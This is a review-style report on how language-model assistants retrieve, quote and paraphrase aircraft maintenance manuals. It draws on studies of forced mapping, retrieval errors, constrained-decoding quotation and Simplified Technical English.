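The symbol ⊨ means "entails". A remark entails an observation if a reasonable person would understand the technician to be reporting it, whatever the wording. "Yeah, it's got the mod" is on-procedure, while "Someone's painted over the plate" is off-procedure, and no step in the flowchart is a correct reply to it.

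If *a* is the step that the assistant names in reply to an off-procedure remark, there are three possible outcomes:

- *fabrication*, if *a* is not in *V*
- *forced mapping*, if *a* is in *V* but *o* entails no observation that leads to *a*
- *correct abstention*, if the assistant names no step and instead redirects the technician, asks for clarification or passes the problem on

Each prompt contained the whole flowchart, so the ten models did not have to search for anything. The prompt also instructed the model to name exactly one next step, but to suggest none if the technician's observation matched nothing in the flowchart. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the replies to off-procedure remarks into the three outcomes. The last column of the table shows how often a model named the correct step when an on-procedure turn immediately followed a fabrication or forced mapping.

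| Model | Correct step, clean conversations | Fabrication | Forced mapping | Correct abstention | Correct step after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 5.0% |
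| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

A low fabrication rate was a poor predictor of a model's other mistakes. GPT-OSS 120B invented the fewest steps of any model but misapplied a real one in 43.1% of its replies. Larger and newer models were not reliably better either. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model abstained correctly slightly more often than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and Llama 3.3 did better than both of the newer Llama 4 models. Qwen3 30B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, came last.

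On ordinary turns, models scored only 70.1% to 85.0%, even though they had the whole procedure in their prompts. If one remark in ten were off-procedure, Llama 3.3 would respond with forced mapping once or twice in 100 remarks, but it would miss the correct step on 13 or 14 of the 90 ordinary ones. Some of those misses may be scoring errors, since the software matched replies to steps by shared words. Models also varied widely in how often they stopped at the end of the flowchart. Qwen3 235B did so 98.5% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 38.8%.

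### Why models force a step

The rate of forced mapping depended heavily on the type of remark. About half of the off-procedure remarks were *coverage gaps*, real symptoms for which the flowchart had no branch. In one example, the assistant asks the technician to check whether incoming parts have a burr. The technician replies that they have checked and mentions a new scoring mark on the guide rail, but doesn't say whether there was a burr, so the assistant should ask. On remarks like this, the rate of forced mapping ranged from 24.0% for Llama 3.3 to 78.2% for Qwen3 30B.

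Models did better when the technician named a specific fault outside the flowchart, such as a cracked insert. They did much better on unrelated questions, such as where to find the lockout procedures for a safety audit. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on 98.5% of the unrelated questions but used forced mapping on 59.2% of the coverage gaps.

Gil de Avalle and colleagues attribute this pattern to wording. They argue that the more a remark resembles the text of the procedure, the more readily a model treats it as part of the procedure. This fits the results, since every model did worst on coverage gaps, which share the most vocabulary with the flowcharts. But coverage gaps are also closer to the job in substance, and the study did not vary the wording while keeping the meaning constant. If the explanation is right, technicians who use the manual's own terms would be at greater risk.

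A mechanic fitting a brake might say, "The new self-locking nut runs down the thread with my fingers." A self-locking nut should resist being turned by hand, so this one may be faulty. But the remark shares many words with the installation step, so a model could easily reply with the torque and miss the possible fault.

### After the first mistake

After a model had fabricated or forced a step, it named the correct step on the next ordinary turn only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time. In the brake nut example, the technician who could not read the plate would tighten the nut to 45 N·m and report back, and the assistant would probably continue from the wrong step. Gil de Avalle and colleagues link this low rate to earlier evidence that models seldom correct themselves after going wrong in a long conversation.

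How much of the drop the mistake itself causes is unclear. The study doesn't report how often models named the right step after a *correct* abstention, which would be the natural comparison. It reports only that they almost never refused a valid remark on those turns (0.5% of the time at most). The simulated technician also follows a fixed script and never objects to bad advice, though a real one might. The measure covers a single turn, so it doesn't show how long the drop lasts.

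### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt reduced forced mapping but did not eliminate it. The researchers rewrote the instructions for the three models that abstained best, so that the main decision was whether to name a step or abstain. Forced mapping fell to between 9.0% and 11.6%, and correct abstention rose to between 87.0% and 89.1%. For Nemotron 3 Super, forced mapping fell from 22.1% to 11.6%.

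Gil de Avalle and colleagues treat this as the limit of what prompting can achieve, because a real assistant has other instructions to follow. That may be too pessimistic. The new prompt still had the model suggest the next step whenever there was one, so it looks usable in a simple assistant. But they tested the prompt only on off-procedure remarks, so it could have made the models worse at ordinary turns. Even at 9.0%, about one off-procedure remark in eleven would get a step that does not apply.

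### How far to trust the figures

The ranking of the models seems reliable. Two people checked 100 of the automatic judge's verdicts, and their agreed labels matched the judge's at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other at 0.83. In the worst case, the judge's errors would move a model's forced-mapping rate by 8.7 percentage points, and by less than 4 for eight of the ten models, without changing the ranking.

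It is much less certain whether the rates would hold in a hangar. A language model wrote the technicians' lines, and its phrasing may be closer to the flowcharts, or further from them, than a real technician's. If forced mapping depends on wording, this difference alone could change the results. All the flowcharts come from one manufacturer, and all the conversations are in English. The test had no search step, so a deployed assistant could make the same errors and also fail to find the procedure.

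The models tested are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. Newer ones may do better, though the Llama results are a reason not to assume so. Since the researchers have released the flowcharts, conversations and code, a maintenance organisation could run the test on a model before buying it.

### When the search fails

Search often fails to rank the right procedure first. *SOPRAG* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested search on operating procedures for data centres, liquid cooling, building management and airline services, with 250 machine-written questions in each field. Ordinary keyword search and vector search ranked the right procedure first for 28% to 67% of questions. The paper's own method, which also maps the equipment, causes and steps in each procedure, did so for 40% to 64%.

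An assistant normally passes several search results to the model, so the right procedure doesn't have to rank first. But in the data-centre collection, even the researchers' method ranked it in the top five for only 64% of questions. For the other 36%, a model given those five results could not have answered from the right procedure.

The answers in the same data-centre test still got a perfect average score for quality. A language model graded them on whether they gave steps and were precise, concise and clear, and an answer based on the wrong procedure can meet all of these criteria.

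Search can also find the right procedure but return only part of it. For *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026), Ha and Islam built an assistant for a Lycoming light-aircraft engine. Like Frontline, it searches images of whole pages, and it passes the five best matches to the model. When they asked how to remove a cylinder, the search missed a continuation page, so the answer was incomplete. The assistant still listed the hand tools, because it took them from a separate table, and this could make the answer look more complete than it was. The study used only eight test questions, too few to establish how often this happens.

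Airworthiness directives pose the opposite problem, because many are similar and a search may return several at once. *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* (Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that runs offline on a small computer and was loaded with 50 FAA directives. When asked how to deal with fibreglass insulation catching fire, the assistant on the small computer recommended sleeving, rerouting and repairing wiring, while the same system on a laptop recommended reworking or replacing air-duct assemblies.

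Rasaq and colleagues report that an answer about this fault merged corrective actions from several directives. Each action was genuine, but a directive is compulsory only for the aircraft it names, so the combination may not have been the required repair for any aircraft. The search contributed to the error by returning similar directives together, and the model then failed to keep them apart. The model was very small, with three billion parameters, and a larger one might have separated the directives.

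### When the model has the right text

Adding a language model to a search of an army truck's manual made fault diagnosis less accurate in one study. In *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Lukens, Bishof and colleagues used an operator's manual that lists 224 malfunctions. They had a language model write 300 complaints, such as the truck struggling to accelerate, and tested whether different systems included the right malfunction among their suggestions. Search alone did so for 86% of complaints. A language model given retrieved text did so for 57% to 64%, and the same model with no retrieved text did so for 70%.

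The gap seems to come from the model's choice of entry rather than from poor reading of the document. The researchers tried raw text from the manual, cleaned text, and a tidy table organised by malfunction, and the tidy table gave the worst result. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so the size of the gap may be a poor guide to current systems. It did have one advantage over search, because it could connect a temperature gauge in the red zone with the entry "Engine Overheats", while the search looked for entries that mentioned temperature.

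The truck study, like the factory flowcharts, shows that restricting a model to the manual's contents largely prevents fabrication but doesn't ensure that it chooses correctly. When the model could describe faults freely, more than three-quarters of its suggestions had no close match in the manual's list, even with retrieved text. Many were plausible causes rather than listed malfunctions. When Lukens and colleagues made it choose from the list, the share without a close match fell below 1.5%, but the model still often chose the wrong entry.

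A model can also find the correct instruction but misstate whether it is mandatory. For *Shall be machined*, Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues wrote 60 test cases from the internal rules of Equinor, the Norwegian energy company. In those rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. They picked the relevant passages by hand, so the models did not have to search for them, and tested models both with and without the passage in the prompt. One passage said that surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil "shall be machined". When asked what *should* be done with such surfaces, GPT-4.1-nano replied that they should be machined, even with the passage in its prompt, apparently because it picked up the weaker word from the question.

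Instructions did not reliably prevent this. In another case, the passage in the prompt required engineers to sign a protocol after repairing a leak. GPT-5-nano's answers used "should" under six versions of the prompt, including one that defined "must" and "should" and one that told it to prefer the stricter action. The wording changed to "must" only when the prompt combined two separate instructions about strictness. The opposite error also occurred when a recommendation to document software tests became a requirement in the answer. These are selected examples, mostly from small models, and the study gives no overall rate for the error. For the brake nut, the examples suggest that a technician who asks "Should I replace the nut?" could get a milder answer than the warning justifies.

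### Memory and the page

The Equinor cases provide some reassurance that a model's memory won't override the manual. In the examples that Garigliotti and colleagues examined, the models generally followed the passage when the prompt included it. They did so even when the researchers inserted an absurd rule that engineers must destroy the device they have just repaired and all the tools they used. This behavior is desirable when the documents are correct and current, but a model will probably follow an outdated revision just as readily.

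A model's memory matters more when the search returns nothing useful and the model answers anyway. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on civil aircraft maintenance without giving them manuals. The models scored between 57% and 69% overall on nearly 7,000 multiple-choice questions about 12 aircraft types and systems. The best model got 82% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320, one of the world's most common airliners, but 54% on the Hawker 800XP business jet. An assistant that answers from memory without saying so would therefore be least reliable on less common aircraft, where a technician may also have fewer experienced colleagues to ask.

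Zhang and colleagues also tested the models that turn text into vectors for search. The best one matched a fault description to the correct one of 27 aircraft systems 33% of the time, while language models did so 62% to 84% of the time. The researchers conclude that vector models capture similarity of meaning better than facts about aircraft. They tested search and answering separately, so their results do not show how often a complete assistant would be wrong.

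The main ways to get the brake-nut torque wrong are using the wrong modification state or revision and misreading a table or figure. None of these evaluations was designed to measure whether an assistant picks the right modification state or revision, and none counted misread tables and figures as a separate error. The closest evidence is the single example of the merged airworthiness directives.

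### What rates of unsupported claims leave out

Vendors and researchers often measure these systems by the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text does not support. In the maintenance tests, this share averaged 17% for the small model that answered from airworthiness directives. For the method of Lin and colleagues, which used GPT-4o, software graded it at between 12% and 23%, depending on the field. The fabrication rates in the flowchart test were lower, at 2.2% to 8.6%, but they are not directly comparable because they count whole replies to off-procedure remarks.

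None of these figures is a current rate for leading models. The most capable models in the maintenance tests date from around 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. It is reasonable to expect the newer models to invent less when they are given the right text, but these tests can't show how much less they would invent on maintenance documents.

Even if a model rarely makes unsupported claims, a long procedure can still be likely to contain one. If each claim is supported with probability *p*, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. At 99% support, an answer with 20 claims would contain an unsupported claim about 18% of the time. At 83%, an answer with five claims would contain one about 61% of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which would lower these figures, but a long removal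 and installation task still has many more chances for error than a one-line answer about a torque value.

The measure also doesn't account for omissions. A summary of a report can leave out a detail and still be good, but a procedure that is missing a step may be dangerous. The measure doesn't show whether the retrieved text was for the right aircraft, either.

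## When should an assistant quote the manual word for word?

An assistant should quote the manual whenever the technician will act on its exact words, such as a torque, a wear limit, a step or a warning. Software can now all but guarantee that quoted words come from the source, which rules out an invented torque of 52 N·m for the brake nut. However, the quoted text may still not apply to the technician's aircraft, so quoting helps only if the assistant shows enough of the surrounding text for the technician to notice a mismatch.

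### Why exact words matter

A quotation reproduces the approved instruction, so nobody has to judge whether the answer means the same thing as the source page, as they would with a generated paraphrase. The technician still needs the source page.

Small changes in wording also matter more in a procedure than in most texts. One wrong digit ruins a torque value, and some models in the Equinor tests changed "shall" to "should". Copying the text exactly avoids both errors.

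Quotations are also easier to check. A program can compare a quotation with the manual character by character, but checking a paraphrase requires judging its meaning, and the language models often used for this are unreliable. *SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem et al., 2025) tested six assistant set-ups on a light-aircraft manual and used a language model to grade the answers. All six correctly answered a question about how to move the aircraft on the ground, but the grader marked three of the answers as unsupported.

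An assistant should quote the manual when someone needs a torque value, because getting the value right matters more than making the sentence easy to read. The main argument against quoting is that manuals can be hard to read, which rewriting can help with.

### Asking the model to quote

The simplest way to get a quotation is to prompt the model to copy the relevant words and put them in brackets. But the model still generates those words, so it can invent a quotation.

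A later paper from the same group, at the University of Toulouse and the Airbus company Airbus Protect, measured how often this happens. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a score called *extraction faithfulness accuracy*, or EFA:

EFA = (quoted spans that appear word for word in the retrieved passages) / (all quoted spans)

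An EFA of 1 means that every quotation is genuine. The lowest score for prompted quotation was 0.371, from the model Mistral-Nemo on a set of medical questions, so about 63% of its quotations were not in the text it had been given. Some of the changes were small. For example, another model quoted a passage about a test open to "anyone" as saying "anyone in the general public".

A program can catch invented quotations by searching the passages for every quotation and rejecting any it doesn't find. But the quotations that pass may still not support the answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well three of OpenAI's smaller models supported medical claims with quotations. An automatic judge rated the quotations that had passed an exact-match check. On the stricter of two ratings, the quotations supported the claim in 36% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. On the more lenient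 rating, the range was 87% to almost 100%. This suggests that most quotations were relevant but many did not support everything in the sentence they were attached to.

### Letting software do the copying

An assistant can avoid invented quotations if the model only points to text and ordinary software copies it. In SEBRAG, the model returns a document and the positions of the first and last words, and a program copies the text between them. For the question "What is this aircraft used for?", the right answer is document 1, words 149 to 153, which the program turns into "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

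The model can still point to the wrong place. Signé and colleagues gave two 70-billion-parameter models the exact text to find and five passages, at least one of which contained it. The models returned the right positions only 3% and 6% of the time, because they had to count words. When the prompt numbered every word, they still succeeded only 59% and 76% of the time.

A model can identify lines by number more easily than it can copy their text. In *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), software numbered the lines of hospital guidelines, the model listed the numbers of the lines that answered a clinician's question, and the software printed those lines. The researchers tested this on 96 questions about acute care, using guidelines that averaged about 750 words. With GPT-OSS 120B, the printed lines contained 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% when the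 model was asked to copy sentences itself. The printed answers were also longer, at 109 words compared with 45.

Three clinicians then compared line selection with a method that seems ideal for a busy technician. The model was prompted to copy the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and label each one as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical for safety.

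| Clinicians' rating of the answer | Line selection | Smallest set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Asking for the smallest set led to a major omission in one answer in six, even though the model was supposed to keep whatever was critical for safety. One answer on treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, gave the main treatment but left out a second drug that the guideline says to prescribe with it. Giving the brake-nut torque without mentioning the new nut would be a similar mistake.

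It is less clear whether the line numbers themselves made the difference, because the prompts also differed. The line-selection prompt instructed the model to choose as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when unsure. The zero in the table may be due more to that instruction than to the numbering. Such an instruction can also make answers long when the document is long. On national guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini selected an average of 441 words per answer.

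Choosing the right text is even harder when the retrieved passages may contain nothing useful. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers using only copied text. They compared its choices with the words that human readers had highlighted in 100 passages. About 65% of the words chosen by the best model, a small one trained for this task, had been highlighted (precision), and it found about 45% of all highlighted words (recall). Together, these give an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100.

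More than half of those 100 passages contained no answer, and general-purpose language models often quoted from them anyway. The small model returned nothing for 60 passages, while Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer quotations, returned nothing for only 35. This resembles forced mapping, since the quoted text is real but doesn't apply. The scores are a poor forecast for maintenance because there were only 20 questions, and Recski and colleagues found it difficult to decide which words in a research paper answer a question. It is usually clearer which step in a manual specifies how tight a nut should be.

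### Restricting the model's next word

Pure copying can't produce a sentence such as "For a modified unit, the manual gives this value", because those words are not in the manual. Signé, Moreno and colleagues wanted an assistant that could write such a sentence and still quote reliably. Their method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding or CHyD, switches the model between two modes as it writes:

- In *standard mode*, the model generates text freely.
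- In *extraction mode*, it can only continue an exact quotation or end it.

An opening bracket starts extraction mode and a closing bracket ends it. The model can switch modes several times in one answer, and it can't finish the answer while a quotation is open.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score, *l*(*v*), and the software converts the scores into probabilities. In extraction mode, CHyD first works out the set *F* of allowed next tokens. A token is in *F* if the quotation so far, followed by that token, appears as a continuous run of text in at least one retrieved passage. The software then replaces the scores:

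- *l′*(*v*) = *l*(*v*) if *v* is in *F* or is the closing bracket
- *l′*(*v*) = −∞ for every other token

Each token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its new score. Since *e* to the power of −∞ is zero, the model cannot choose a token that would make the quotation inexact. If *F* is empty because the quotation has reached the end of a passage, the software closes the bracket.

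Suppose that the search for the brake nut has returned two passages, with this invented wording:

- Installation: "Pre-mod units: tighten the nut to 45 N·m. Post-mod units: tighten the nut to 60 N·m."
- Removal: "WARNING: Discard the self-locking nut after removal. Do not use it again."

The technician has said that the unit is modified. The model writes "For your unit," and opens a bracket. If each word is one token, the quotation could develop like this:

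| Quoted so far | Allowed next words, apart from the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any word in either passage |
| "tighten" | "the" |
| "tighten the" | "nut" |
| "tighten the nut" | "to" |
| "tighten the nut to" | "45" or "60" |
| "tighten the nut to 60" | "N·m" |

The fifth row is the dangerous one. Suppose the model's scores there are 2 for "52", 1.5 for "60", 1 for "45" and −1 for the closing bracket, and every other option has negligible probability. Without the restriction, the invented value, "52", would be the most likely choice, at 49%. The restriction rules out "52", leaving probabilities of 59% for "60", 36% for "45" and 5% for the bracket. This prevents fabrication, but it makes both the correct value and the value for the wrong brake about twice as likely.

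*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an earlier system that used this kind of masking. It blocked any token that would make a quotation differ from its source, but let the model write its own claims. CHyD adds a version designed for settings such as aircraft maintenance and a measure of how often its quotations are genuine.

### How well the restriction works

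Signé, Moreno and colleagues compared CHyD with prompted quotation on three models. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Test set | EFA, prompted quotation | EFA, CHyD |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, multiple choice | 0.628–0.964 | 0.981–1.000 |
| Medical, free-form answers | 0.371–0.795 | 0.992–1.000 |
| General knowledge | 0.793–0.939 | 0.984–1.000 |
| Aerospace, correct passage only | 0.763–0.962 | 0.983–1.000 |
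| Aerospace, with four distracting passages | 0.747–0.941 | 0.986–1.000 |

CHyD's few failures seem to have occurred when the model produced a bracket and a letter as a single token. The software did not recognise this token, so the model wrote the "quotation" in standard mode. An exact-match check afterwards would catch most of these failures.

The models were small, and two had only four and eight billion parameters. Larger ones probably invent fewer quotations when asked to copy, which would narrow the gap. None of the test sets contains a maintenance manual, and even the aerospace questions have little to do with maintenance. The researchers selected them from the questions on aeronautics and space, such as when the Space Race began, in SQuAD 2.0, a general reading-comprehension test.

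Making the quotations genuine did not always improve the choice of text. On the medical multiple-choice set, CHyD raised the share of Mistral-Nemo's quotations that exactly matched the reference answer from 30.9% to 41.5%, but the passages there averaged only about five tokens, so there was little text to choose from. On the aerospace set with distracting passages, which is closer to what a search returns, Mistral-Nemo's share fell from 29.9% to 26.0%. The other two models' shares barely changed.

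Signé and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish faithful extraction, which their method enforces, from the reasoning that selects a passage, which it leaves to the model. Another limit is that EFA counts only what is inside the brackets, so an assistant that wrote "tighten it to 52 N·m" in its own words and then accurately quoted the warning would get a perfect score.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On the longest passages, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds instead of 1.6 to 2.5, which is still far quicker than searching a manual by hand. Access to the model may be a bigger obstacle, since the method has to change the model's scores at every token and online model services don't usually allow that. Line selection avoids this problem because it works with any model that can return a list of numbers.

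### Opening the certified page

The most cautious design has the model generate no procedural text. In *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, Jo (2026) built a search tool for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) that runs beside the manufacturer's manual viewer. A vector search finds the 50 tasks whose titles and chapter headings best match the technician's question. A language model then ranks them and returns only a list of numbers. If the list is malformed, the software uses the vector search order. The technician picks a task and opens the official page.

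The search index contains titles and headings but not the text of the steps, which the document viewer displays. Titles change less often than steps, so a new revision rarely disrupts the search.

For a large automatic test, GPT-4o wrote 49,643 questions about 8,229 tasks in Boeing 737 manuals, many of them with typing errors. The model that most often ranked the right task first did so for 79% of questions and put it in the top five for 92%. Keyword search ranked it first for 47% and in the top five for 73%. A model with four billion parameters put the right task in the top five almost as often as one with 70 billion, so a maintenance organisation could run the tool on modest hardware.

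Ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline then made 197 searches, half of them in Korean although the manual was in English. The right task was in the top ten results for 91% of searches (96% in English, 86% in Korean), and a search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that their usual method took about six minutes, or fifteen when they were new to the job.

Those savings are probably overestimated. Jo timed the new tool but relied on the technicians' estimates for the old method. The technicians had also just read the official title of each task before rewording it as a question, so they knew what they were looking for. A technician with a leaking brake has to work out which task applies, and that can take longer than recognising a title.

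The tool has no information about which aircraft is in the hangar, and it performs poorly on tasks with nearly identical titles. But its mistakes are easier to spot than those of an assistant that gives a one-line answer, because the technician sees a list of titles, opens a whole page and can tell, for example, that it describes the wrong valve.

Opening a page does not solve the brake-nut problem, though. The Boeing manual that Jo uses as an example has separate tasks for removing a landing-gear brake and installing it, so a technician who opens the installation task may not see a warning in the removal task.

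### When a true quotation misleads

Quotations are most dangerous when they start or stop in the wrong place. CHyD's rule allows a quotation to begin and end anywhere, so the model could quote only "use it again" from "Do not use it again", or leave out "Pre-mod units" and quote the rest of that sentence. Both quotations would count as faithful. Signé, Moreno and colleagues give a real example in which NEST, another method that copies text, copied a single digit from the number 117 and so reported the wrong number of aircraft.

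The usual tests reward short quotations. One question in the SEBRAG test is how to clean the fuel strainer, and the reference quotation is "with compressed air". A system that added a caution about eye protection would score lower, though its answer would be more useful to the person doing the work.

Tables are hard to quote because a value's meaning depends on its position. "60" means little without its unit, the row that names the nut and the column that names the modification state. A footnote may also change the meaning. Recski and colleagues preserve some of this context by keeping each table in one piece when they split up documents and putting the section titles at the top of each passage. Ive and colleagues tested only running text, and one of the omissions their clinicians found was a detail about the size and position of a kidney stone that the guideline had put in a table.

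A quotation from an outdated revision of the manual will still pass every check against the retrieved text. The only way to prevent this is to limit the assistant's library to current documents for the right aircraft.

The loaded text may also differ from the manual. Jo's system used a model to transcribe manual pages for previews, and about 1.85% of characters were wrong. Some of those errors are probably harmless differences in spacing, but if the model misread a digit, a program that copies the text exactly will repeat the error. Technicians can open the official page with one click in Jo's design, but one who takes a torque value from the preview without checking the page could use the wrong number. Quotations that matter should therefore appear as an image of the page or come from the publisher's own text.

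Finally, the manual can be wrong. An assistant that reproduced the Beechcraft drawing of the trim drum would have passed on the manufacturer's error. Quotation can't prevent this, but it keeps the error in a form others can recognise. Maintenance organisations already have to record and report faulty instructions, so an assistant could display any open report next to the step it concerns.

### The smallest unit that is safe to quote

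An assistant should quote the relevant step and anything else in the manual that could change what the technician does at that step, because the shortest quotation that answers the question is often too short to be safe. It should then do the same for each passage it adds, until there is nothing left to add.

The manual's step for the brake nut is "tighten the nut to 60 N·m". That value applies only to modified units, so the answer has to include that condition. A technician could be wrong about whether a unit is modified, so the answer should also give the other value and its condition. The technician may be reusing the old nut, so the answer should include the warning from the removal task. That warning means the technician needs a new nut, so the answer should also link to the parts catalogue.

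| What must accompany the step | What could go wrong without it | In the brake-nut case |
|---|---|---|
| Task title and effectivity | The technician follows the right step for the wrong equipment | "Brake unit, installation", with the aircraft it covers |
| Revision | The value may have been withdrawn | The revision number and a link to the page |
| Complete sentences | A missing "not" or "only if" changes the meaning | "Do not use it again", in full |
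| Table headings, units and notes | The technician reads a value from the wrong column | 45 and 60 N·m, each with its modification state |
| Warnings and cautions about the step or its parts, wherever they are | The work is unsafe even though the value is right | The warning from the removal task |
| Conditions, required order and earlier steps that it depends on | The technician does the step too early or when it doesn't apply | Any check of the new nut before tightening |
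| Cross-references | Part of the work is missing | A link to the new nut in the parts catalogue |

Software should build these units when the organisation loads the manual, using the manual's own structure of tasks, steps and warnings. The model would then only choose a unit, and the software would display all of it. This would be safer than having the model assemble the unit when the technician asks the question. In the hospital test, a model that had to pick out the critical sentences itself made major omissions in one answer in six.

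Software can attach a warning to the step below it, but it may not recognise that a warning in the removal task matters during installation. Someone who knows the work would have to check those links, starting with parts that technicians must replace, such as self-locking nuts, split pins and seals, and check them again after a revision. None of these studies tested such prepared units on a maintenance manual, so it is not known how much work this would take or how many omissions it would prevent.

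Longer quotations also take longer to read. If technicians read in glances as short as those in the helicopter study, the 45-word answers from the hospital test would take one or two glances and the 109-word answers two or three. Technicians could read the brake-nut unit quickly enough if the assistant put the step and the warning first and the revision details below.

Some steps have so many conditions and cross-references that quoting one in full would fill several screens. The assistant should then open the manual to the beginning of the task and highlight the step, because a quotation that long is no quicker to read than the page.

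## When does a paraphrase help, and what can it lose?

A paraphrase helps when a technician needs to understand what a dense paragraph means, why a step is in the procedure or how two documents relate. It is a poor way to deliver the step itself, because one changed word can alter the instruction. Manufacturers already write many manuals in simplified language, so rewording them also adds little clarity.

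### The case for rewording

In the survey by Chaparro and colleagues, 30% of technicians agreed that they sometimes felt they needed a manual to understand the manual. Better writing can also save time. The same report cites a revision of the Boeing 737 engine-change procedure that kept the technical information and significantly reduced the hours the job took.

The strongest reason to paraphrase is that most maintenance personnel who work from English manuals are not native English speakers. *Improving quality of maintenance through Simplified Technical English* (2015) gives the figure as 80%.

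AeroSafety World's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007) describes two maintenance errors attributed to misreading. In the first, which is anecdotal, a service bulletin "proscribed" a procedure, but the technician took this to mean "prescribed" and did what the bulletin prohibited. In the second, a Japanese operator flew an aircraft for five days without batteries in a backup system for the emergency exit doors. Seven of the eight replacement battery cases were empty, and the mechanic who should have checked them had reportedly misread the English manual.

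A paraphrase can help when quoting a step wouldn't answer the question. A technician who asks "Why can't I reuse this nut?" wants a reason, and if the manual contains one, the assistant can put it in plain words. Novices may also want an overview of the job before they start, as the trainees in the helicopter study seemed to.

When an answer combines several documents, the assistant also needs to add a sentence of its own. Suppose the manual gives the brake-nut torque by modification state, and a service bulletin lists the serial numbers of modified units. If the assistant only quotes both, the technician has to work out which value applies. The assistant can instead add, "Your serial number is on the bulletin's list, so use the value for modified units." Neither document contains that sentence. It is the most useful part of the answer and the part that most needs checking, because a mistake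 there would give the technician the wrong torque.

### Simplified Technical English

In the late 1970s, European airlines asked the aerospace industry for a form of English that would make maintenance documents easier to read. The result, Simplified Technical English, has a set of writing rules and a dictionary of about 1,000 general words, to which writers can add technical names and verbs.

International standards for aircraft maintenance documents have required Simplified Technical English since 1987. Each word in it has one approved meaning, so "fall" can only mean to move down by gravity, not to decrease. Writers may use "start" but not "begin", "commence" or "initiate". The rules also call for active verbs, short sentences and lists for complex actions. However, the chairman of the group that maintains the language told AeroSafety World that it is difficult to say how correctly writers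 use it.

An assistant that rewords a maintenance manual may make it harder to follow. If the manual's step is "Stop the power supply", the assistant might write "kill the power" in one answer and "switch it off" in another. A native speaker would hardly notice, but a technician with limited English would have to learn three expressions for one action.

A rewrite can easily change the meaning, even in the standard's own examples. One changes "The test can be continued by the operator" to "Continue the test", which turns a permission into a command. Another replaces "Extreme cleanliness of oxygen tubes is imperative" with an instruction to make sure that the tubes are fully clean, and adds that this helps to prevent explosions. The new warning is clearly better, but it includes a reason that was not in the original. A manufacturer's writer can add that reason because they know the system,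 while an assistant has to find it in the documents or guess.

### Does simplified wording improve comprehension?

Paraphrasing seems to help a little, mainly with difficult documents. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette ran the first test on working technicians, described in the FAA's *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996). At eight US airline sites, 175 licensed technicians each received one work card and a comprehension test of 19 or 20 questions. The cards covered four jobs, two easy and two difficult, and were real ones that Boeing had written before and after it adopted simplified English.

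Technicians who used the simplified cards got 14% of the questions wrong, compared with 18% for the others, a difference of less than one question on a 20-question test. Most of the gain came from the difficult cards and from non-native speakers, though there were only about 18 non-native speakers. A redesigned page layout made no difference.

*To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviewed five trials of simplified text from the 1990s. Only two found a significant overall benefit, the Boeing work-card trial and an earlier one with 127 engineering students. In both, the benefit was limited to the harder documents. None of the five found that people worked significantly faster with simplified text.

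Two of the trials without a significant result tested only non-native speakers, who should have benefited most. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors at Mexican aviation schools, and *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart) tested 41 technician students in Canada. Scores were slightly better with the simplified text in both trials, and the weaker readers in Stewart's group seemed to gain more. A trial with only 41 participants could easily miss an effect of this size.

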